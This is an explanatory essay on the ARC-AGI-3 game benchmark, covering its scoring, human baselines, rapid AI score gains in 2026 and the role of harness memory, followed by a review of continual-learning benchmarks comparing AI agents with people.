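The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and takes one action at a time. The controls are at most five ordinary keys, an undo key, and the option of clicking on a cell. Nothing changes between actions, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The instructions for AI systems begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and the rest covers only how to reply.

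In a public game called cd82, for example, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen. A new player has to find out which key turns the container, which one dips it, and that the pattern is the target. Each game has at least six levels. The first is deliberately easy, and the later ones combine rules the player has already met.

The designers left out many of the cues that helped players in Dubey and colleagues' experiments. The games have no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures of things like keys, and they don't use conventions such as green for "go". The games rely on more basic ideas, including solid objects, symmetry, gravity and characters with goals. To check that two games weren't too similar, the designers asked whether a single program that solved both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They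 also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. They allowed exceptions for first levels, and random play solves one of those once in 355 tries.

### Can people solve every game?

The foundation tested members of the public in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, and the staff asked them to stop an attempt after 20 minutes and ended it after 30. 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. The median was 8.1 minutes for successful attempts and 5.9 for unsuccessful ones.

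According to the foundation, humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of about ten first-time players finished all the levels of each game. This doesn't mean that a typical person can finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games. In one game, all ten players finished, but in another, only 2 of 14 did. Across all the public games, players finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

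The foundation revised or dropped games that fewer than two people finished, but this is a fairly weak filter. Suppose only 20% of people can finish a certain game. The chance that at least two of ten players finish it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 62%,

so the game would probably pass.

The foundation's comparison between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI uses two different measures. The first is the share of games that at least two people finished, and the second is the average score of a single player. In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 calls the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning choosing an analysis to get the desired result. That is too harsh, since the foundation states its rule openly. Two OpenAI employees estimate in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester would score 48% on the public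 games under the rules for AI systems. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the estimate fits well with the 42% of attempts that succeeded.

### How the scoring works

Action efficiency is the number of actions a person needs to complete a new task, divided by the number the AI system needs. ARC-AGI-3 calculates it separately for each level and squares it. If *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the system takes, then

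level score = (*h* / *a*)²,

up to a cap slightly above 100%. A level the system doesn't finish scores zero. If people need 10 actions, the scores are as follows.

| System's actions | Action efficiency | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 14 | 0.71 | 51% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% |

To find *h*, the foundation takes the players who completed the level, ranks them by number of actions, and uses the middle player's count. With an even number of players, it uses the higher of the middle two counts, so the third-best player sets the baseline whether four or five people completed the level. In one public game, only 3 of 13 players got past the fourth level, so the second-best of those three sets every later baseline. The baseline therefore reflects a typical *successful* player, who can be well above average on hard levels.

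The foundation originally used the second-best player as the standard. It changed the rule because an early choice in at least one level could rule out the shortest route, so one lucky run could make the standard unfair. This change and a higher cap together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 through 5, for a total of 15. A system's score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completes, so a system that completes only the first four gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays. The total score is the average over all the games.

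The paper is inconsistent about the cap on each level's score. Its text says that a level can score at most 115%, but its formula caps the efficiency at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 1.15² = 132%. ARC Prize's scoring guide also gives 1.15 as the maximum for a level, so the text is probably right. The difference is usually small, because no game can score more than 100%. For example, a system that takes half as many actions as people on the first four of five levels and 25% more on the last would score 98% with the lower cap and 100% with the higher one.

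A separate rule can affect scores much more. To save money, the foundation stops a system that has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, so it can't go on to the next one. Suppose a system needs six times as many actions as people on the first of five levels, while it works out the controls, but would match people on the other four. It would score 94% without the rule and zero with it. The paper calls the rule's effect on scores negligible, which is roughly true for a system that is equally slow on every level, since it would earn at most 4% anyway. The benchmark also can't distinguish a system that would learn a game slowly from one that would never learn it.

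### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the paper. A much simpler program, StochasticGoose, had won a preview competition in 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and explored those. The preview used different games, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that extensive searching could get a program through some levels that language models failed.

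ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games to explain why two models from the spring still scored only 0.43% and 0.18%. It describes three common kinds of failure:

- **Noticing effects without using them.** In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had worked out by the fourth action that one key turned the container. By the sixth, it had seen another key dip the container in paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to copy the pattern.
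- **Mistaking the game for a familiar one.** GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at bricks. Prior knowledge misled it in much the same way that the princess misled Dubey and colleagues' players.
- **Winning for the wrong reason.** Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions with a false idea of what clicking did. It kept this idea in the second level, where it no longer worked, and never recovered.

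Scores rose rapidly from July. The table shows some of the best results on the semi-private games.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
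| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls what information it keeps. ARC Prize's results table gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95%, which matches Astra's score on the Provider Adapter harness. The high scores since then therefore probably come from that harness too.

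Opus 5's score of 30% could have two very different causes. The model would get that score if it finished every level with 1.8 times as many actions as people, or if it matched people on three games in ten and failed the first level of the others. The second explanation is probably closer to the truth. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a frontier model has worked out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve.

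Astra seems to have avoided the failures of the spring partly by keeping precise notes. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, which controls moved them, and the exact order of its next moves. Other models also took notes, but the foundation found Astra's unusually compact and accurate.

Many current models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.2% and 35% respectively. A model can therefore be good at finding a rule in examples chosen for it and still be poor at working out a game's rules for itself.

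### Does memory belong to the learner?

Astra's two scores in September came from the same model on the same games, so the gap of 37 percentage points is due to the harness and settings. The dispute over which score to use began in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI was surprised because the model could already complete long video games such as Pokémon FireRed.

Its staff found two problems in the foundation's harness. First, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, the harness dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew beyond 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 screens of 4,096 cells each.

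OpenAI then changed two settings. It kept the private reasoning from turn to turn and used compaction, which summarizes a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. These changes raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text the model produced to a sixth. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the higher figure with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score comes from the semi-private games and the foundation's harness, so it isn't clear which model was better.

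Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. He told The Decoder that general settings are fair if they weren't designed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but thought this was acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

The ARC Prize Foundation now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between turns and uses compaction. The foundation says in its testing policy that the two are used to answer different questions and that it will label each result.

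With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. So for Astra, retaining earlier turns mattered much more than reasoning longer before each action.

The Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparing models with people. The testers in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier, whereas a model on the Standard harness is like a person whose thoughts are erased after every move, leaving only a few notes. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models and for testing whether a model can decide what is worth writing down. The foundation argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too. But a person who forgot everything between moves would probably also do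 badly, and that wouldn't show that they learn slowly in ordinary life.

This argument covers only memory that works the same way for every task. A harness can also contain strategies that its designers worked out by playing the games. In a variant of one public game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored zero with or without the harness. The foundation has released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. In such cases, the designers have done some or all of the learning.

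Harnesses built by software companies are harder to classify. Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade* reports 96.15% for GPT-5.6 Sol's first run on the public games, compared with OpenAI's 38.3% and 13.3% on the original harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that let Opus 5 search a log of the game and write programs to plan its moves. Opus 5 solved every level. These self-reported results suggest that models had more ability in July than the official scores showed, but people in the foundation's tests had no such tools.

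### Fewer actions, but free thinking

The most direct evidence on learning speed is that Astra, run in the Provider Adapter harness with maximum reasoning, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level. The baseline comes from first-time players who completed the level, so it excludes people who gave up. Astra's lead is large enough that it may often beat a smart person too, although we can't tell from a comparison with the middle player how often it would beat the quickest of the ten.

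The benchmark counts only actions that affect the game. A system can reason for any length of time before each action, or call other software, without lowering its score. Suppose a person finishes a level with 80 actions in eight minutes. A system that needs only 40 actions but reasons for a minute before each would have an action efficiency of 2, even though it would take 40 minutes, five times as long as the person.

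The foundation compares Astra's times under each harness with one another, but not with people's times. It does compare costs. Astra's 99.9% run on the semi-private games cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. Testers received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. If they finish 42% of attempts, as they did on the public games, each finished game costs about $35 in pay, a tenth of Astra's cost per game. The foundation also estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy per game. The price of using Astra covers much more than electricity, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but Astra evidently uses a lot of computation to reduce the experience it needs.

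Learning from less experience matters most when mistakes are expensive, as in the refund example. Astra's game score doesn't show that it would learn quickly enough for tasks with a tight deadline.

### How new and how varied are the games?

The private games protect the test from simple memorization, and the foundation says they use mostly different mechanics from the public ones. Developers could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style. This wouldn't reveal the rules of a private game, but it could teach the model how to explore games of that kind, as AdA's training in XLand did. The foundation tries to exclude systems that developers prepared specially for ARC-AGI-3, but it can't inspect everything in a commercial model's training. The rise from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months could have come from better general reasoning, practice on similar games, or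 both.

It is also unclear whether the private games are harder than the public ones. According to the paper, the private games are significantly harder for both people and AI, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games, which supports the paper. This disagreement makes it risky to compare Astra's 62.7% directly with OpenAI's estimate of 48% for people on the public games.

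All the games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Unlike the courier, a player doesn't have to repeat an action many times to separate its effect from luck. Results also appear immediately, and players can often undo a mistake or restart the level. The games therefore lack much of what makes trial and error slow.

Each game also has a fixed goal, which a player can recognize by reaching it, whereas in many jobs a newcomer may have to learn what a manager or client would count as a good result. The foundation describes Astra's results as a major milestone but says that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

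### Other new games and written manuals

Other evidence suggests that the ability isn't confined to ARC-AGI-3. Reasoning models had already matched people's pace in VGDL games, and GPT-5.4 had succeeded in strange programming languages. OpenAI also cites an example from the researcher Ethan Mollick: GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. That is only one game, though, and the training data probably included a great deal about the first *Slay the Spire*.

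The foundation also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for combat and another to predict where patrols would move, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. This approach resembles that of the systems described earlier that write a game's rules as code and plan with them, but Astra is a general model that chose its own tools as it met new obstacles. The foundation attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

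What one system learns can also help another. Agno gave several models manuals that GPT-5.6 Sol had written for the public games, so that they could start from instructions instead of from scratch. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 88.78% and 96.42% in two runs. DeepSeek V4 Flash had reached only 50.1% when its run was stopped early. Only GPT-5.6 Sol also played without a manual, so how much the manuals helped the other models is unknown.

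GPT-5.6 Sol completed 180 of the 183 levels in its first run, using 9,422 actions. In its best "warm" run, when it could draw on earlier play, it completed all 183 with 7,189 actions, or 24% fewer. In another warm run, it completed only 179.

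## Can current systems learn a job that takes people months?

Current systems can improve over a series of related tasks if they have a record of the earlier ones, but tests from 2026 suggest that they learn only part of what they could from it. Most of these tests also cover tens of tasks, while a new employee may handle thousands in the first few months. Learning a puzzle game in minutes, as the best models now do in ARC-AGI-3, is therefore only weak evidence that a system could learn a whole job.

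### How long people take

On average, learner drivers in Britain have about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice before they pass their test. At two hours a week, that takes about eight months. In the United States, a private pilot needs at least 40 hours of flying and an airline pilot usually needs 1,500. These are legal minimums, so they don't show when a particular pilot became competent.

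People usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Averaged over many learners, the time a task takes often falls roughly as a power of the number of repetitions:

time for attempt *n* = time for the first attempt × *n*^(−*b*).

Suppose a bookkeeper needs an hour for her first tax return, and the time per return falls by 20% with each doubling of the number she has done, so that *b* is about 0.32. Her tenth return takes 29 minutes, her hundredth 14, and her thousandth between six and seven. Her time per return falls more over the first ten returns than over the next 990.

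Jobs also take months to learn because some of their tasks, like the surgeon's rare complications, seldom come up.

### Doing a task and learning to do it

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, publishes 50% time horizons for AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of the tasks that it has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time it takes people who already have the relevant expertise. It excludes the time they spent gaining that expertise, though people can easily mistake time horizons for learning times. If a translator spent years learning a language and then three hours translating a contract, only the three hours would count.

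The horizon was about 110 minutes for o3, a leading model of 2025. By May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the longest METR's tasks can measure. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean the model could learn a 16-hour course as quickly as a student.

Being good at programming is also different from knowing a particular program. In a small comparison on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. A model that matched the contractors would still lack what the maintainers had learned on the job.

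A model's time horizon partly reflects its ability to learn. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons partly to models' better ability to adapt to their mistakes, which is a kind of learning. Longer tasks should require more of it, since people learn about a month-long project as they work on it. But a time horizon doesn't show whether a model that finished one project would do the next any faster.

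### How a model can keep what it learns

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post, compares the loss of what a model learns in context to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people can't form new lasting memories. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, describes the possible remedies with one formula:

(θ, s) after learning = U(θ, s, e).

Here θ is the model's parameters, s is whatever the system stores outside them, e is its new experience, and U is the rule that uses the experience to change θ, s or both.

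The simplest way to change s is to keep the full record of earlier work and include it in the model's input. This preserves all the evidence, but the record eventually outgrows the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. If a job produces 50,000 tokens of records a day, a window of a million tokens is full after 20 working days. Each task also costs more to run as the record grows, because the model has to take in the old material again. Over 100 tasks of 10,000 tokens each, it takes in about 50 million tokens instead of one million. Developers can lower the price by reusing earlier calculations.

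Written notes take up less room. The system can read all its notes before each task or search for the relevant ones. But a note may preserve a wrong conclusion after the evidence is gone. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, a system called EvoTest added to its instructions a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked.

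Notes can also take the form of skills, which are reusable instructions for a type of task. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways for models to write skills from experience, using 20 real-world tasks. Every method did better than having no skills, but none was best for every task and model. The methods helped most with clear, repeatable procedures and least with open-ended work, and stronger models didn't reliably write better skills.

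Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, θ, so the lessons take up no room in the input. But someone has to collect suitable training data, run the training and check the result. Fine-tuning can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning badly damages an ability the model already had. Researchers described this problem in 1989, in networks that learned one task after another.

Learning a new task can damage an old skill because different skills share parameters. Suppose a tiny model with parameters w₁ and w₂ computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned w₁ = w₂ = 5, so it correctly outputs 10 when both inputs are 1. A new task requires the output 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Training on this task alone lowers w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because x₂ is 0. The model's output when both inputs are 1 then falls from 10 to 6.

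Setting w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 9 would have satisfied both tasks. Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, can find this solution. Other methods discourage changes to parameters that matter for old tasks, or freeze the model and add a few new parameters for each new task.

Test-time training updates a model's parameters while it is in use. In one version, the model makes several attempts at a problem, an automatic scorer grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The model can learn without waiting for the next round of fine-tuning, but many jobs have no reliable automatic scorer. The updates could also weaken old skills before anyone checks them.

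### Learning over a series of tasks

A rising score doesn't prove that a system is learning, because the later tasks may simply be easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system on the same tasks with and without its experience of earlier ones. They measured

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (best possible score − score without).

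In one of the six series, the system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the fraction of them it doesn't use. If it needs nine queries without experience and six with it, its score rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The best possible score is 1, so it has gained 0.2 of a possible 0.6, or 33%. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so the system also has to discard some of what it has learned.

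The table shows average gains over the six series, which also include software engineering, sales forecasting and poker.

| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which shortens long records | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| The model's own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
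| Mem0, which searches stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full record | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| The model's own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record works better than dedicated memory tools. It did outperform most of the tools they tested, but Mem0 matched it with the same model and at the same price. The results also varied greatly between series. Claude Code achieved 65% of the possible gain in sales forecasting. The top-ranked system learned almost nothing from a series of disease studies, although experts had judged that the series contained a learnable pattern.

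The best average is only a quarter of the possible gain. But a person would also fall short of 100%, and Asawa and colleagues compared each system only with itself. The models are from early 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

*Continual Learning Exam* resembles actual jobs more closely. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each with five levels. In one task, the system works for a team that maintains a computer chip. It compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix, reviews security, and writes a notice for customers. Later levels use results from earlier ones. The system has to satisfy every item on a level's checklist, which averages 27 items, before moving to the next level.

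The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42% of the levels with one attempt at each. With feedback and a chance to revise, it passed 48% and finished 28 of the 120 tasks. These scores are weaker evidence about learning than the benchmark's name suggests. A system that fails the second level automatically fails the three after it, and later levels have longer checklists, so scores could fall from level to level even if the system remembered everything. Opus 5 passed the second level in 66% of the tasks where it got that far, and the fifth in 70%.

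To find out how much experience helped, researchers would need to compare the system with a copy whose memory they reset before each task. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) includes a similar comparison, in which agents do five series of 100 subtasks both in sequence and independently. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the idea to machine-learning research by measuring how an agent's earlier projects affect its later ones.

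New employees also learn from colleagues who show them what to do. *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models benefit from similar help. After a model attempted a computing problem, it received either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code. It then had to solve the same kind of problem with new inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems with the explanation and code, but only 6% with the answer alone. All seven models scored at least 32 percentage points higher when given the explanation and code. Adapting someone else's program is a modest kind of learning, but many people start a job that way.

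The models learned much less from past cases. In another part of *AhaBench*, they saw the solutions to six mysteries, then questioned a partner to solve another. Only one of the five models, Qwen 3.6 Plus, clearly did better with this experience than without it, scoring 37 out of 100 instead of 24.

Cheng and colleagues also had models run a vending-machine business for a simulated year, which passes too quickly to count as a year of practice. GLM 5.1 earned an average of $2,884 over five runs, but profit is a poor measure of learning because a model may already know how to run such a business, and because the models saw at most eight summaries of recent events before each decision.

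### Comparisons with people

In mid-2025, people clearly learned faster than models from repeated play. In *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025), eight students played 20 rounds of Twenty Questions, and all gained more points than Claude, the best model in the test. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports a similar result for groups playing a series of coordination games. With one kind of feedback, human groups needed about 0.9 fewer rounds with each new game, while groups of models improved less and sometimes got worse. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already old.

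A flat learning curve doesn't always indicate poor learning. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) describes a game in which partners repeatedly identify things from each other's descriptions. People started with about five conversational turns per correct guess and ended with about two, whereas models needed about two throughout. The models gave exhaustive descriptions from the start, so they had little room to save turns. But they didn't develop the shared shorthand that people did.

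Li and colleagues' comparison is more recent and more favorable to AI. They wrote 20 text games with unfamiliar hidden rules, including one in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but working hard doesn't. AI agents played each game for five or ten rounds, and 21 to 30 college students tried each one through the same interface. In the table, improvement is the average rise in score per round.

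| Player | Highest score | Average score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Five best students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that the five best students reached higher peak scores than any agent. But they chose these students afterwards, by their highest scores, so a typical student's peak must have been lower. Opus 5 therefore probably did better than most students, at least over five or ten rounds.

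The agents' improvement depended on keeping a record. With a simpler harness that discarded the agent's history after every round, Opus 5's scores fell slightly over time instead of rising. Some models had trouble applying what they had learned to new situations. When the characters or layout changed each round but the rules stayed the same, Claude Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast, while Opus 5 slowed by only 14%. Most jobs require this kind of transfer because new situations, such as serving a new customer, usually differ from earlier ones.

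People seem to have a larger advantage when they can work on a problem for days. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied programming contests in which nobody knows the best possible solution and entrants can submit better ones for up to two weeks. They converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

The study compared agents with a solver that has no memory, makes independent attempts and keeps the best. If one copy of this solver makes ten times as many attempts as another, the best attempt overall is ten times as likely to come from the first copy as from the second, so the first copy's rating is 400 points higher. A solver that keeps learning from its attempts should gain more than 400 points whenever its effort increases tenfold.

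On 14 open-ended problems, several agents gained rating faster than this at first, but by the time they had used close to 100 million tokens, all four were gaining more slowly than the solver with no memory. On one packing puzzle, dividing 100 million tokens between three fresh sessions gave a rating 264 points higher than using them all in one session, enough to win about 82% of the time. Starting again therefore helped more than the experience the agent had built up. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent may commit to an approach early and then find it hard to abandon.

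By contrast, in seven contests lasting 10 to 14 days, the best human entrants tended to improve their ratings more with each doubling of their time than with the one before. Liu and colleagues compared people and agents over the same timeline in only one contest. Two agents plateaued within three days, and the ten best human entrants eventually overtook them.

This comparison favors people somewhat. Liu and colleagues chose entrants who finished near the top, who are more likely to have improved late, and some entrants may have held back good solutions until near the end. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, which are not the newest models. Still, the entrants kept improving their solutions long after the agents had nearly stopped improving theirs, and learning a job takes longer than any of these contests.

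Updating the model's parameters didn't prevent the slowdown either. When Liu and colleagues used test-time training on the packing puzzle, the model's gains fell back toward those of a solver with no memory. This test used one small model and one puzzle, so it is weak evidence against the method in general.

### Is continual learning the main gap?

Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls continual learning "a huge bottleneck" in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for the podcast and found it hard to get them to do ordinary human work. According to *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a less skeptical reply, Patel thinks that today's AI can't replace most white-collar workers because it can't learn continually.

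Two researchers took similar positions in 2025. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that language models can't learn on the job. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about the bottleneck, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. He also told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which suggests that better storage alone would not be enough.

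Anthropic's leaders were more optimistic. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said there was some evidence that continual learning is not as difficult as it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The tests from this autumn don't support that prediction, but nearly all of them kept the models' parameters fixed, so they provide little evidence about newer methods that update the parameters.

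Patel also argued in a December 2025 essay (reposted in Grilo, 2026, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*) that AI companies were training many separate skills into their models in advance, which would make little sense if they were close to building a human-like learner. This may be evidence of what the companies expected. But advance training could be worthwhile even with a very good learner, because every copy of the model would then have the skill from the start.

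The low scores for long-term memory are another argument for a major gap. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 0% for storing new information from recent experience. Its sample questions are about details such as the name of someone the user met yesterday and the ending of yesterday's draft of a novel. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the same scores in ways that stop strengths from making up for weaknesses. Under one such formula, GPT-5's score for working memory falls from 44% to about 2% because the model scored zero on the part that tests sound. Its score for long-term storage is zero under every formula.

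These scores are more than a year old, and an agent that saves notes could probably answer many of the sample questions today. Whether its notes should count is a question that also arose about harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. An employer probably wouldn't care where the agent stores a client's name, as long as it uses the name correctly. But drawing the right lesson from a hundred cases is much harder than remembering a name, and current systems have more trouble with it.

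The optimistic view doesn't necessarily require a new method. Long inputs and notes could hold local facts while developers regularly retrain the model on everything else. This combination may be enough for a job with clear procedures and a modest number of facts to remember. Li and colleagues' results support the optimistic view for short periods, because agents with fixed parameters learned unfamiliar rules about as well as good students.

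Retraining helps less with knowledge that is new or private. If a developer releases a model every three months, a fact that emerges at a random time will first appear in a release more than six weeks later on average, even if the developer can add facts right up to the release date. An office could fine-tune its own copy on its private facts, but it would probably have to do so again whenever it moved to a newer model.
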